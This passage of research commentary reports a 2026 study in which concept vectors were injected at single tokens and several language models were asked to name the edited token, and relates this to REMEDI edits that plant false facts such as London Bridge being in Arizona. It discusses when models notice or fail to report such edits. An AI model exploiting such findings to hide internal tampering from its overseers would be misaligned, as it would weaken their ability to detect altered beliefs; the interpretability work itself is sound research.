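The test most similar to a REMEDI edit changes a single token. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector at one of ten marked tokens, or at none of them, and asked the model which token had been edited, with "none" as a possible answer. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right token 44–66% of the time on average. When there was no edit, they wrongly named a token in 11–37% of cases. The success rates are somewhat inflated because the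 researchers chose the layer, strength and concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

Random vectors of the same length did not work in this test, so the size of an edit alone doesn't determine whether a model can locate it. A model may also carry a trace of an edit without reporting it. When Zou and colleagues reset the outputs of 32 attention heads to their values from an unedited run, the models answered "none" much more often, even when heads in a later layer still supplied the location.

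REMEDI's vectors for COUNTERFACT might be easier to detect because they are long, enter at an early layer and represent something meaningful. But the question in these experiments indicated that someone might have altered the model's representations. The experiments didn't test whether a model would detect an edit to London Bridge unprompted, or whether detecting it would make the model less confident that the bridge is in Arizona.
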